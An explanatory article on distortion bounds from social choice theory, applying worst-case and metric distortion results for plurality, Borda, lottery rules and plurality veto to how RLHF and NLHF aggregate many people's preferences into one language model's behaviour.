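# Distortion bounds for setting one AI system's behaviour from many people's values

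## What does it mean to set one AI system's behaviour from a population's values, and how is the error measured?

Distortion measures how much a group of people loses when someone makes one decision for all of them while knowing only part of what they want. It comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a single decision. Researchers have recently applied it to AI systems. A large language model answers millions of people from one set of trained weights, and those people disagree about how it should answer. For example, some want a blunt reply to a medical question and others want a cautious one. The developer has to choose one way for the model to behave in each situation, but it cannot observe people's values directly. It usually has a record of which of two responses people preferred.

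The distortion is the average benefit people would get from the best available behaviour, divided by the average benefit they get from the chosen one. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while 2 means people get half the benefit they could have had.

### Alternatives, utilities and voting rules

An alternative is one of the m options from which the developer chooses one. In an election, the alternatives are the candidates. For a language model, they are usually the possible responses to one prompt. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, also consider probability distributions over responses, but they reject the model's parameter settings as alternatives because nobody could compare them.

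The alternatives can also be written principles. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a model judges responses against it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people disagree about principles as well as responses, and that someone must still decide what happens when two principles conflict.

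A person's utility for an alternative is a number for how good that alternative is for them. Write u_i(x) for person i's utility for alternative x. With n people, the average utility of x, also called its utilitarian welfare, is

(u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x)) / n.

If the developer knew these numbers, it would pick the alternative with the highest average. It rarely knows them, and Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) give the usual reasons in *Optimal social choice functions*: people find it hard to put exact numbers on options but much easier to compare and order them, and everyday choices reveal the order of people's preferences but not their strength.

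The input is a profile, the full list of people's reported rankings. A voting rule turns a profile into either one alternative or a lottery, which is a probability distribution over alternatives. A language model's output for a fixed prompt is already a lottery, because the model samples its answers. The average utility of a lottery is the mean of its alternatives' average utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

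Four voting rules come up throughout this subject, and a profile of 23 people from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much their results can differ. Four people rank the alternatives A > B > C, four rank them A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | How it chooses | Outcome for the 23 people |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The alternative with the most first places wins | B, with 9 against 8 for A and 6 for C |
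| Borda | The alternative with the highest average win rate against the others wins; with three alternatives this amounts to 2, 1 and 0 points per ballot | C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A |
| Copeland | The alternative that wins the most head-to-head majority contests wins | A three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | The outcome is a lottery that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise majority comparison | B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11, C with 1/11 |

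The Copeland tie comes from a majority cycle. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so each alternative wins one contest. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. The rankings alone are not enough to determine which of these outcomes is best for the 23 people, because they leave out how much each person cares.

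### Distortion, with an example

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of this missing information. Their voters were software agents, each with an exact utility for every candidate, in an election that recorded only the order. For a given population,

distortion = (highest average utility of any alternative) / (average utility of the outcome chosen).

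Suppose that a model can give a two-line answer X or a step-by-step answer Y. Ana and Ben mildly prefer the short one: each has utility 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. Chloe cannot follow the short answer at all, so she has 0 for X and 1 for Y. The majority picks X. The total utility of X is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2 and that of Y is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. The distortion is 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5. (Totals serve as well as averages here, since the number of people cancels.)

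A developer who sees only the three ballots cannot detect the mistake. Ana and Ben would cast the same ballots if their utilities were 1 for X and 0 for Y, in which case X would be the right choice. They would also cast them if they were almost indifferent, with utilities of about 0.5 for each option. The totals would then be about 1 for X and 2 for Y, so picking X would give a distortion of about 2. The distortion from picking X can't exceed 2 if each person's utilities add up to 1, as they do here. Picking Y against the majority can give a distortion of 5, which happens when Ana and Ben have utilities of 1 for X and 0 for Y and Chloe has 0.5 for each, making the totals 2.5 for X and 0.5 for Y. X is therefore the safer choice on these ballots, even though it was the wrong one for these people. A lottery that picks X with probability 8/13 and Y with probability 5/13 is safer still, because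 it keeps the distortion to at most 13/9, about 1.44, whatever the hidden utilities are.

The worst-case distortion of a voting rule is the largest value the ratio can take over all populations the assumptions allow, so it is a guarantee for every such population. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys fifteen years of these guarantees, which get much weaker as the number of alternatives grows. The average distortion is instead the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare obtained, assuming that utilities come from a stated probability distribution. When lower numbers are better, as with distances between people and alternatives, the ratio is inverted so that 1 still means no loss.

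Recent work on AI, including *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), often uses the best lottery over alternatives as the benchmark instead of the best single alternative. Without further constraints, the two benchmarks have the same value, because a lottery's value is a weighted mean of its alternatives' values and cannot exceed the largest of them. The benchmarks differ once training restricts which lotteries the model may use.

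### Putting utilities on one scale

Adding up utilities makes sense only if one unit means the same for everybody, but a person's choices don't fix that unit. The standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measures strength of preference by choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B lies 70% of the way from C to A on that person's scale. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary. Multiplying Chloe's utilities by 10 leaves her choices unchanged, but it makes her wishes far outweigh Ana's and Ben's in the total.

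The economist Amartya Sen worked out which comparisons between people a given calculation requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the cases. Finding the alternative with the highest total requires only that everyone's utility be measured in the same unit, and each person's zero can be set anywhere. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero. If we add 1 to all six utilities in the example, Y still leads by 0.6, but the totals become 4.8 and 4.2, and the distortion falls from 1.5 to about 1.14.

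Researchers normalise people's utilities to put them on a common scale. Under the unit-sum convention, each person's utilities are nonnegative and add up to 1 over all alternatives. Under the unit-range convention, each person's best alternative gets 1 and their worst gets 0. *Fair Utilitarianism* traces this 0–1 scale to Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 credited it to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) require only that every utility lie between 0 and 1, which they note assumes less than either of the other conventions.

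The choice of scale can change the distortion a lot. On the unit-range scale, Ana and Ben's values for X and Y become 1 and 0 while Chloe's stay at 0 and 1, so X has the higher total, 2 to 1, and the majority chose correctly. If values only have to lie between 0 and 1, Ana and Ben might each have 0.01 for X and 0 for Y. The totals would then be 0.02 for X and 1 for Y, a distortion of 50, and lowering Ana and Ben's values for X would raise it without limit. When there are many alternatives, unit-sum also gives more weight to picky people. Someone who likes only one response out of a hundred can give it the full 1, while someone equally happy with fifty of them gives each 0.02.

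An average utility measures something only if one person's utility can be compared with another's, and there is an old philosophical objection to such comparisons. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Arrow built his theory of social choice on the same view, treating a statement such as "Ana prefers X more than Chloe prefers Y" as meaningless.

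The usual reply is that the common scale is a rule of fairness and isn't meant to measure feelings. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares it to giving each voter one vote. Everyone gets the same amount of utility to spread over the alternatives, so nobody can dominate the result by having or reporting larger utilities. He also acknowledges that normalisation is partly a technical convenience, because there is little hope of a reasonable bound without it.

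Equal weight is fair when people have roughly equal stakes, but sometimes they do not, which weakens this reply. A person asking about a drug interaction may have far more riding on the answer than someone who is just curious, and rescaling both people's utilities to the same range removes that difference. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that, in a choice between two options, total utility is highest when votes are weighted in proportion to each person's stake rather than equally.

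Aziz offers a second reply that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If an outcome has a distortion of 1.5 on the normalised scale, no other available outcome gives everybody at least 1.5 times their present utility and somebody more than that. This remains true however we rescale each person's utilities, so Robbins could accept it. But the guarantee is weak. When people want conflicting things, almost any change makes somebody worse off, and an outcome can pass this test while leaving Chloe with nothing.

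Boutilier and colleagues list three assumptions behind the approach: people have numerical utilities, these utilities can be compared between people, and the goal is to maximise their sum. They accept that none of the three holds in every setting. Critics also object to the goal of a high average, mainly because of how it allows minorities to be treated.

### Where disagreement enters the training of a language model

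The standard way to bring people's preferences into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps.

1. The developer shows a person two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better, and repeats this over many prompts and many people.
2. It fits a reward model, which gives each response x a score r(x). The scores should predict the recorded choices through the Bradley–Terry formula: the probability that x beats y is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.
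3. It trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, while keeping it close to the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two output distributions have moved apart. The developer either caps it (a KL constraint) or charges a penalty for it.

The second step erases people's disagreement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare X with Y once. X wins two of the three comparisons, so the fit gives it a lead of ln 2, about 0.69, at which the formula gives X a two-thirds chance of winning. The lead would be the same if Chloe barely minded which answer won, or if the comparisons came from one person who found the answers nearly equal and chose X two times in three. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting choices are noisy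 readings of one shared truth. Gölz and colleagues call the result a "mythical user", whose utilities best explain everybody's comparisons but who need not resemble any of them.

The third step can then enlarge the mistake. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(t·r(x)), where t grows as the penalty weakens. If X and Y start out equally likely, a t of 1 makes X twice as likely as Y, and a t of 5 makes it 32 times as likely, even though Y was the better answer for these three people.

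Fitting one reward therefore amounts to using a voting rule, and in the simplest case it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Some developers aggregate earlier, keeping only the majority's preference between each pair of responses before fitting a reward. Halpern and colleagues identify this approach with the Copeland rule. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't use a reward. It trains the model towards an equilibrium where people, on average, prefer no other allowed policy to the model's own, much like a maximal lottery.

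This field also uses the Bradley–Terry formula to describe how an individual chooses. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β, called the inverse temperature, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. When β is near 0, the person chooses almost at random, and when it is very high, they nearly always pick the better option.

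### Three sources of error

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, called for studying distortion in this setting. They split preference learning into two problems, generalising to new outputs and aggregating the views of people who disagree, and observed that RLHF research had worked almost entirely on the first. Gölz and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically define and analyse distortion for alignment methods. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since reworked the results for RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Distinguishing three ways in which a trained model can fall short of the best average utility helps clarify what these analyses cover.

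Distortion measures the error caused by information missing from what people report. Ana, Ben and Chloe answered honestly and completely, and there was nobody else to ask, but the majority still chose the poorer response because the ballots didn't record how much Chloe cares. A million people in the same proportions would produce the same result. Gölz and colleagues therefore define distortion in the limit of infinitely many comparisons.

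**Sampling error** arises because a developer hears from only some of the population. If a population splits evenly between two responses, the share found in a random sample of 1,000 will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and in a sample of 100,000 by about 0.16. The bounds of Gölz and colleagues include this error as a separate term that shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this error alone, taking average utility as the target and examining how much data is needed to recover the ranking when users' utilities may differ in any way. A larger sample does not help if the people in it are unrepresentative. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited evaluators through crowdwork and contracting firms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and suggest borrowing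 from the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies.

**Failure to generalise.** People judge a few responses to a few prompts, and the reward model has to score everything else. Gölz and colleagues set this problem aside by analysing one prompt at a time. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that a reward model fitted as a weighted sum of fixed features of a response can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one. The annotators' answers are enough to order that pair correctly, but one set of weights has to fit every comparison at once, and misranking the pair can improve the fit on the rest.

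## How bad can the error be when only rankings are known?

Suppose everyone reports an honest and complete ranking of the m alternatives, so that only the strength of their preferences is unknown. The earliest results on distortion show how much error this missing information alone can cause. If each person's utilities add up to 1, every deterministic rule (one that always names a single alternative) has a worst-case distortion that grows at least in proportion to m². The best lotteries reduce this to order √m. If utilities have no common scale, rankings are almost useless in the worst case.

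### Utilities with no common scale

If people's utilities aren't on a common scale, the distortion of a deterministic rule has no upper limit. When one person ranks response A first and another ranks B first, a rule that picks A may give up a utility of a million from B to gain a utility of 1 from A.

A lottery does only slightly better. Boutilier and colleagues consider a profile in which every alternative is somebody's favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of the m alternatives a probability of 1/m or less. If the person who ranks that alternative first cares enormously about it, and nobody else cares much about anything, the lottery obtains only about 1/m of the available utility, so its distortion is about m. A developer could guarantee the same distortion without asking anyone, since a uniform random draw picks the best alternative with probability 1/m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues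 (2024) therefore call the unrestricted problem degenerate in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*.

Procaccia and Rosenschein dealt with this by assuming that a person's ranking fully determines their utilities, with each alternative worth its Borda score. Even then, most well-known rules had a distortion that grew in proportion to m. Later work mostly makes the milder unit-sum assumption, and so does the rest of this section. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, notes that utilities based on distance don't need such an assumption, because a common space already puts everyone on one scale.

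### Plurality loses at most a factor of m²

Under the unit-sum convention, each person's utilities for the m alternatives add up to 1, so their first choice must have utility at least 1/m, but every alternative ranked below it could have utility 0. In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) use this to bound the distortion of plurality in three steps.

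1. The n people have n first places to share among m alternatives, so the plurality winner has at least n/m of them.
2. Each first place is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's total utility is at least n/m².
3. No alternative is worth more than 1 to anyone, so the best total is at most n.

The distortion is therefore at most n divided by n/m², which is m².

The true worst case is about half as large. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) identifies the utilities that make a given choice look worst. The winner's supporters are indifferent between all m alternatives, so they each give it only 1/m. Everyone who prefers a particular rival to the winner splits their utility equally between that rival and the alternatives they rank above it. Everyone else gives all their utility to their favourite. For plurality, these utilities give a worst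 case of exactly 1 + m²/2.

With four responses, the worst-case distortion is 9, and four people are enough to reach it. Each person has a different favourite, and the tie goes to A. A's supporter values all four responses at 1/4, and B's supporter values B at 1. The supporters of C and D both rank B second but value it as much as their favourite, at 1/2. The total value is 0.25 for A and 2.25 for B, which is nine times as much.

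### No deterministic rule does much better

Anshelevich and colleagues give a profile showing that even a rule that uses the whole ranking cannot avoid such losses. In a version with 100 people and 102 responses, each person has a different favourite. Fifty of them rank a response Y second, and the other fifty rank a response Z second.

Nobody ranks Y or Z first, though both look like good compromises. If everyone gives utility 1 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, Y and Z each have a total utility of 0, and picking either gives infinite distortion. The rule therefore has to pick one person's favourite. Suppose that person ranks Y second. They may be indifferent between all 102 responses, and if everyone else gives the chosen response 0, its total utility is 1/102. The fifty people who rank Z second may like it as much as their own favourite, which gives Z a total of just over 25. The distortion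 is then 2,551.

With m alternatives, the same construction gives 1 + m(m − 2)/4. For large m, this is about half of plurality's worst case, so no deterministic rule can improve on plurality's guarantee by much more than a factor of two.

### Why Borda's distortion is infinite

The Borda rule often picks a response that many people rank second and nobody ranks first. Three people and four responses are enough to show this:

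- Person 1 ranks them A > C > B > D.
- Person 2 ranks them B > C > D > A.
- Person 3 ranks them D > C > A > B.

Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points per ballot, so C wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. But each person may have utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for everything else. C's total utility is then 0, any other response has a total of 1, and the distortion is infinite. If people must strictly prefer whatever they rank higher, C can have a tiny positive utility instead, and the distortion can still be as large as we like. Anshelevich and colleagues credit Procaccia and Rosenschein with the proof that Borda's distortion is unbounded.

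C also beats each of its rivals by two votes to one, so the Copeland rule picks C and the maximal lottery picks it with probability 1. Being allowed to randomise therefore does not help the maximal lottery here.

The same three rankings also fit a population for which C is clearly the right choice. If each person likes their top two responses equally, C has a total of 1.5 and each of the others has 0.5. A rule with finite distortion still cannot pick C. Picking A, for example, keeps the distortion on these rankings to at most 19/3, or about 6.3.

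### Lotteries bring the loss down to about √m

A lottery can give some probability to every alternative that might matter a great deal to somebody, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that this still leaves a loss of order √m. Suppose there are 100 responses and 100 people, with the people split into ten blocs of ten, each with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten favourites a probability of 1/10 or less, and the bloc behind that favourite may care about nothing else while the other ninety people are indifferent between all 100 responses.

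The neglected favourite then has a total utility of 10.9, with 10 from its own bloc and 0.9 from everyone else. Every other response has a total of 0.9. The lottery's expected total is at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, so its distortion is at least 5.7.

The number of blocs matters because it pulls in two directions. With t equal blocs, the neglected favourite is worth about n/t. The lottery gets about n/t² from its small chance of picking that favourite, plus about n/m from the indifferent people. The ratio is roughly

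1 / (1/t + t/m).

The ratio is largest when there are t = √m blocs, where it equals √m/2. With fewer blocs, the lottery can give each favourite a better chance, and with more, each bloc is too small for its strong feelings to count for much.

Boutilier and colleagues also designed a lottery, now called the harmonic rule, that comes close to this limit. An alternative in someone's kth place is worth at most 1/k to them, because k − 1 others are worth at least as much and the person's utilities sum to 1. The rule gives an alternative 1/k points for each kth place, so an alternative's points are never fewer than its total utility. Half the time, the rule draws an alternative with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it draws one uniformly at random.

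If the best alternative has many points, the first kind of draw picks it often enough. If it has few points, its total utility must also be low, and a uniform draw, which always yields an average utility of 1/m, does not do much worse. Together, the two cases give a distortion of at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), about 47 for 100 alternatives. Ebadian and colleagues confirm that the rule's worst-case distortion is of order √(m log m). The rule also ensures that nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking, and no rule with that property has a better order of distortion.

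Ebadian and colleagues removed the logarithm with their Stable Lottery Rule, whose distortion is at most 2√m. The rule first draws a committee of √m alternatives from a stable distribution, meaning that for any alternative, the expected number of people who prefer it to every committee member is less than n/√m. Such a distribution always exists. The rule then picks a random member of the committee with probability 1/2, and otherwise picks uniformly from all m alternatives.

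On average, fewer than n/√m people prefer the best alternative to every committee member, and each of them accounts for a loss of at most 1. Everyone else likes some member at least as much as the best alternative. The committee members' combined utility therefore falls short of the best alternative's by less than n/√m on average. The uniform draw has an expected total utility of n/m, and √m times that is enough to cover the shortfall. The same guarantee holds if each person's utilities are scaled to have a maximum of 1 instead of a sum of 1. The harmonic rule does worse when the maximum is 1, with a distortion slightly above order m^(2/3).

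These guarantees cover all possible profiles, and a particular set of rankings may allow a much smaller loss. Boutilier and colleagues gave an efficient way to compute the best lottery for any given profile. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, three people rank three alternatives a > b > c, b > a > c and a > c > b. Picking a about 59% of the time and b about 41% keeps the distortion to about 1.54, whatever the hidden utilities.

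| Alternatives (m) | √m | Best lottery's worst case lies between | m² | Plurality's worst case, 1 + m²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 and 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 and 20 | 10,000 | 5,001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 and 200 | 100,000,000 | 50,000,001 |

### What the bounds mean for a language model

The guarantees depend heavily on what counts as an alternative. If a developer samples four responses to a prompt and asks people to rank them, m is 4 and the guarantees are reasonable. But they only limit how much worse the chosen response can be than the best of those four, and all four might be poor.

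If every possible response counts, m is enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10^470 different 100-token responses, and the square root of that is about 10^235. The distortion can't be that large, because the number of people also limits it. If the developer picks one of the n people at random and uses their favourite response, each person has at least a 1/n chance of getting the response they like best, so the distortion is at most n. When m is far larger than n², no lottery can guarantee much better than this. With a million users, this guarantees only one millionth of the achievable utility, which is too little to be useful to a developer.

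The hard cases also depend on people being indifferent between all m alternatives, which is plausible for four decent answers. If the alternatives are all strings of 100 tokens, indifference would mean valuing gibberish as much as a good answer. Excluding gibberish helps, but a good answer may still have thousands of acceptable paraphrases, and the unit-sum convention gives very little weight to anyone who likes them all equally.

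Distortion can be huge even when the average loss per person is not. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues measured this loss as regret, the difference between the best average utility and the one obtained. Plurality's regret is never more than 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many alternatives there are, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less. For the best lottery, the worst case lies between 1/4 and just under 1/2. Plurality's distortion grows with m because the chosen alternative's utility can shrink towards zero, which makes the ratio very large. For the same reason, lotteries reduce distortion far more than they reduce regret.

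A developer may also have to choose before seeing all the options, since new responses and new models keep appearing. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, study a setting where alternatives arrive one at a time and a rejected alternative cannot be chosen later. For deterministic rules, the worst-case distortion rises to about (2/3)mn when m is large enough for their construction. In that construction, half of the current choice's supporters prefer each new alternative, and everyone else ranks it last. Whether or not the rule switches, its choice then has half as many supporters as before, and eventually only one. The harmonic rule can be adapted to this setting and keeps its guarantee of order √(m log m).

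A noisy ballot can convey some of the information about strength of preference that an exact ranking leaves out. Caragiannis and Procaccia considered software agents that each cast one vote, choosing an alternative with probability equal to its utility. The expected number of votes for an alternative is then its total utility, and the distortion approaches 1 when there are many more agents than alternatives. Gölz and colleagues drew on this idea to show that noisy pairwise comparisons can stop the loss from growing with m.

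### The complaint that distortion favours plurality

Many people who study voting consider plurality one of the worst rules in common use. It ignores everything below each voter's first choice, and it suffers from the spoiler effect, in which similar alternatives split their supporters' votes. Suppose 60 people want a blunt answer and 40 want a cautious one. If three candidate responses are blunt and nearly identical, each may get 20 votes, and the cautious response wins with 40. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so this could easily happen when people vote on their responses.

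Plurality's distortion is of the best order a deterministic rule can achieve, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland, which use the whole ranking and have much better reputations, is infinite. Alipour and Goyal (2026) argue in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that such counterintuitive results have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems. They also find that Borda and Copeland do better than plurality once people's rankings are noisy.

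The complaint matters for AI because standard RLHF, in its simplest form, ranks responses the way the Borda count does, and NLHF resembles a maximal lottery. By the classical measure, both would do infinitely worse than counting first choices.

Plurality also achieves the best order of distortion of any deterministic rule when people strongly prefer their favourites. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah assume that each person's second choice is worth at most a fraction α of their first. Plurality's distortion is then of order α²m² + 1, where m is the number of alternatives. With 100 alternatives and an α of 1/10, the distortion falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100.

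Boutilier and colleagues studied the worst-case approach alongside two models that assume utilities come from a probability distribution, and called it the least practical of the three.

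## Does the error shrink if people's values can be placed in a common space?

Under the unit-sum convention, losses grow with the number of alternatives, partly because one person's utilities don't constrain anyone else's. Metric distortion adds a constraint by treating people and alternatives as points in one space. An alternative's distance from a person measures how bad it is for them, so everyone ranks nearer alternatives higher. If responses differ only in how cautious they are, the space could be a line from blunt to cautious. Under this model, the best deterministic rule has a worst-case distortion of 3, and the best lottery has one between 2.1126 and 2.1248, however many alternatives there are.

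Distances are never negative and are the same in both directions. They also satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. The voting rule uses only the rankings, so its guarantee must hold for every space that fits them. When distance is the cost, the distortion is the average distance to the chosen alternative divided by the smallest average distance to any alternative.

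### Why no deterministic rule beats 3

Suppose that Ana prefers X to Y, Ben prefers Y to X, and the two responses are a distance of 2 apart. These rankings fit two very different situations:

- Ana is at X and Ben is halfway between the responses. Ana's costs are 0 for X and 2 for Y, and Ben's are 1 for each. The totals are 1 for X and 3 for Y.
- Ana is halfway between the responses and Ben is at Y. The totals are now 3 for X and 1 for Y.

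The person in the middle is indifferent, but moving them slightly towards the response they rank first barely changes the totals. A deterministic rule must choose the same response in both situations, so in one of them the total distance to its choice is three times the total distance to the alternative. A coin flip has an expected total of 2 in either situation, which is a distortion of 2. As Shah notes, no lottery can do better on these rankings, because making either response more likely raises the expected total in one of the two situations.

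With only two alternatives, majority rule achieves the bound of 3, and Ghasemi and colleagues give a short proof. Let D be the distance between the winner X and the loser Y. Anyone who prefers X is at least D/2 from Y, and at least half of the people prefer X, so the average distance to Y is at least D/4. Anyone who prefers Y is at most D farther from X than from Y, and at most half of the people prefer Y, so the average distance to X exceeds the average distance to Y by at most D/2. That is at most twice the average distance to Y, so the average distance to X is at most three times the average distance to Y.

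### Plurality veto

With more alternatives, there may be no majority winner, as in the cycle among the 23 people introduced earlier. Plurality veto achieves a distortion of 3 in every case. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, describe the procedure:

1. Each alternative starts with one point for every person who ranks it first.
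2. People take turns, in any order. Each person removes one point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points.
3. There are as many points as people, so the last person removes the last point, and the alternative that loses it wins.

For the 23 people, the points change as follows:

| People, in order of their turns | Points they remove | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
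| Start | | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Four with A > B > C | 4 from C | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Four with A > C > B | 4 from B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Nine with B > C > A | 8 from A, then 1 from C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Four with C > A > B | 4 from B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two with C > B > A | 1 from B, then 1 from C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C loses the last point and wins. To see why its cost is at most three times the minimum, match each person v with the person v′ whose first place supplied the point that v removed. Every person removes one point and supplies one, so this pairs everybody exactly once, as *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) explains. The winner w still had points when v took a turn, so v likes w at least as much as the first choice of v′. Call that first choice t, and let x be the best alternative. Then

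d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, x) + d(x, v′) + d(v′, t) ≤ d(v, x) + 2d(v′, x).

The last step holds because v′ is at least as close to t as to x. Adding this up over all the pairs counts everyone's distance to x three times, so the total distance to w is at most three times the total distance to x.

The order of the turns can change the winner. If the 23 people take their turns in reverse order, B wins instead of C. Both outcomes meet the guarantee, but a result that depends on who went first is hard to justify. Kizilkaya and Kempe therefore designed a version in which everybody removes points continuously and at the same time. On these ballots, A runs out first and then C, so B wins.

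Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced metric distortion in 2015. They proved that the Copeland rule has a distortion of 5 and conjectured that some rule could reach 3. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang lowered the bound to 4.236 in 2019, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). Their rule was more complicated than plurality veto, a later simplification. Many familiar rules do much worse. Plurality and Borda both have a distortion of 2m − 1 for m alternatives, which is 199 when there are 100.

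The assumption also helps in the earlier setting where alternatives arrive one at a time. Ghasemi and colleagues show that the best deterministic guarantee is then between √13 (about 3.61) and 4.236, however many people and alternatives there are.

### Better guarantees from lotteries

The simplest lottery is the random dictator rule, which picks a person at random and uses their favourite alternative. With n people its distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, which is barely better than plurality veto when the population is large. Researchers conjectured that some lottery could achieve 2, as the coin flip does for Ana and Ben. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan disproved this in 2022 by constructing elections for which no lottery can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126.

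Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) gave the first lottery with a distortion clearly below 3, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*. A maximal lottery has a distortion of 3 in the metric model, but it comes close to that limit only when nearly half the people are clustered tightly around the best alternative. Charikar and colleagues mixed it with a rule that does well in those cases, lowering the distortion to 2.753. Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Qilin Ye independently reached 2.5. They mixed a maximal lottery in equal parts with a variant of plurality veto, in which an alternative's probability is proportional to the average number of points it holds during the process.

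Shah then reached a distortion bound of 2.1441 with a single lottery instead of a mixture. The method starts from a stable k-lottery. For any challenger, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to all k alternatives drawn from this lottery is at most 1/(k + 1). When k is 1, this is a maximal lottery, and as k grows, it approaches the random dictator rule.

Such a lottery exists for every k. Suppose the challenger also comes from a lottery, and we make our k draws from the same one. The challenger and the k draws then all have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the person's favourite, and the challenger wins with probability 1/(k + 1). Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some single lottery does at least this well against every challenger.

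In a random-size stable lottery, the size k is random. Shah's rule draws k only from the values 1, 2, 9 and 10, and it has to fix the lottery before drawing k. A small k gives weight to an alternative that many people like moderately, while a large k gives weight mainly to alternatives near the top of people's rankings. Shah guided OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to produce all the proofs, then verified the results.

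Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, generalise the condition further. If a person prefers the challenger to one draw with probability r, they prefer it to all k draws with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues replace r^k with any continuous function that never decreases as r grows. Their paper's first version gave a bound of 2.13713, and the current one gives 2.1248, which is within 0.013 of the lower limit for all lotteries. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of the analysis. GPT-6 Astra also showed that the best distortion this family of rules can achieve is about 2.1247.

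These lotteries need more than the pairwise comparisons that developers usually collect. A rule that uses only the share of people who prefer each response to each other response cannot have distortion below 3, even with a lottery, and a maximal lottery achieves that limit. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) puts the best distortion without a lottery between 3.112 and 3.932. Keeping only the majority's preference in each pair, as some developers do, raises the limit for lotteries from 3 to 4, according to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

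Asking people to choose the best of three responses instead of two would reduce the error. A stable 2-lottery can be computed using only the share of people who choose each response in each group of three, and Cai and colleagues prove that its distortion is 7/3, about 2.33.

### When do values fit in one space?

The triangle inequality links different people's preferences. If Ana likes both X and Y and Chloe likes X, then Chloe must like Y fairly well too. Her distance to Y is at most the sum of her distance to X, Ana's distance to X, and Ana's distance to Y. If each of these is 1, Chloe's distance to Y is at most 3.

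It also limits how much people's stakes can differ. A person's costs for X and Y can differ by at most the distance between X and Y, and must add up to at least that distance. So if the choice matters a great deal to one person, nobody else can be happy with both responses. For example, if a nurse would be perfectly satisfied with either a two-line answer or a step-by-step one, both answers must be at the same point as the nurse. Chloe, who can't follow the short one, would then have to be indifferent between them too.

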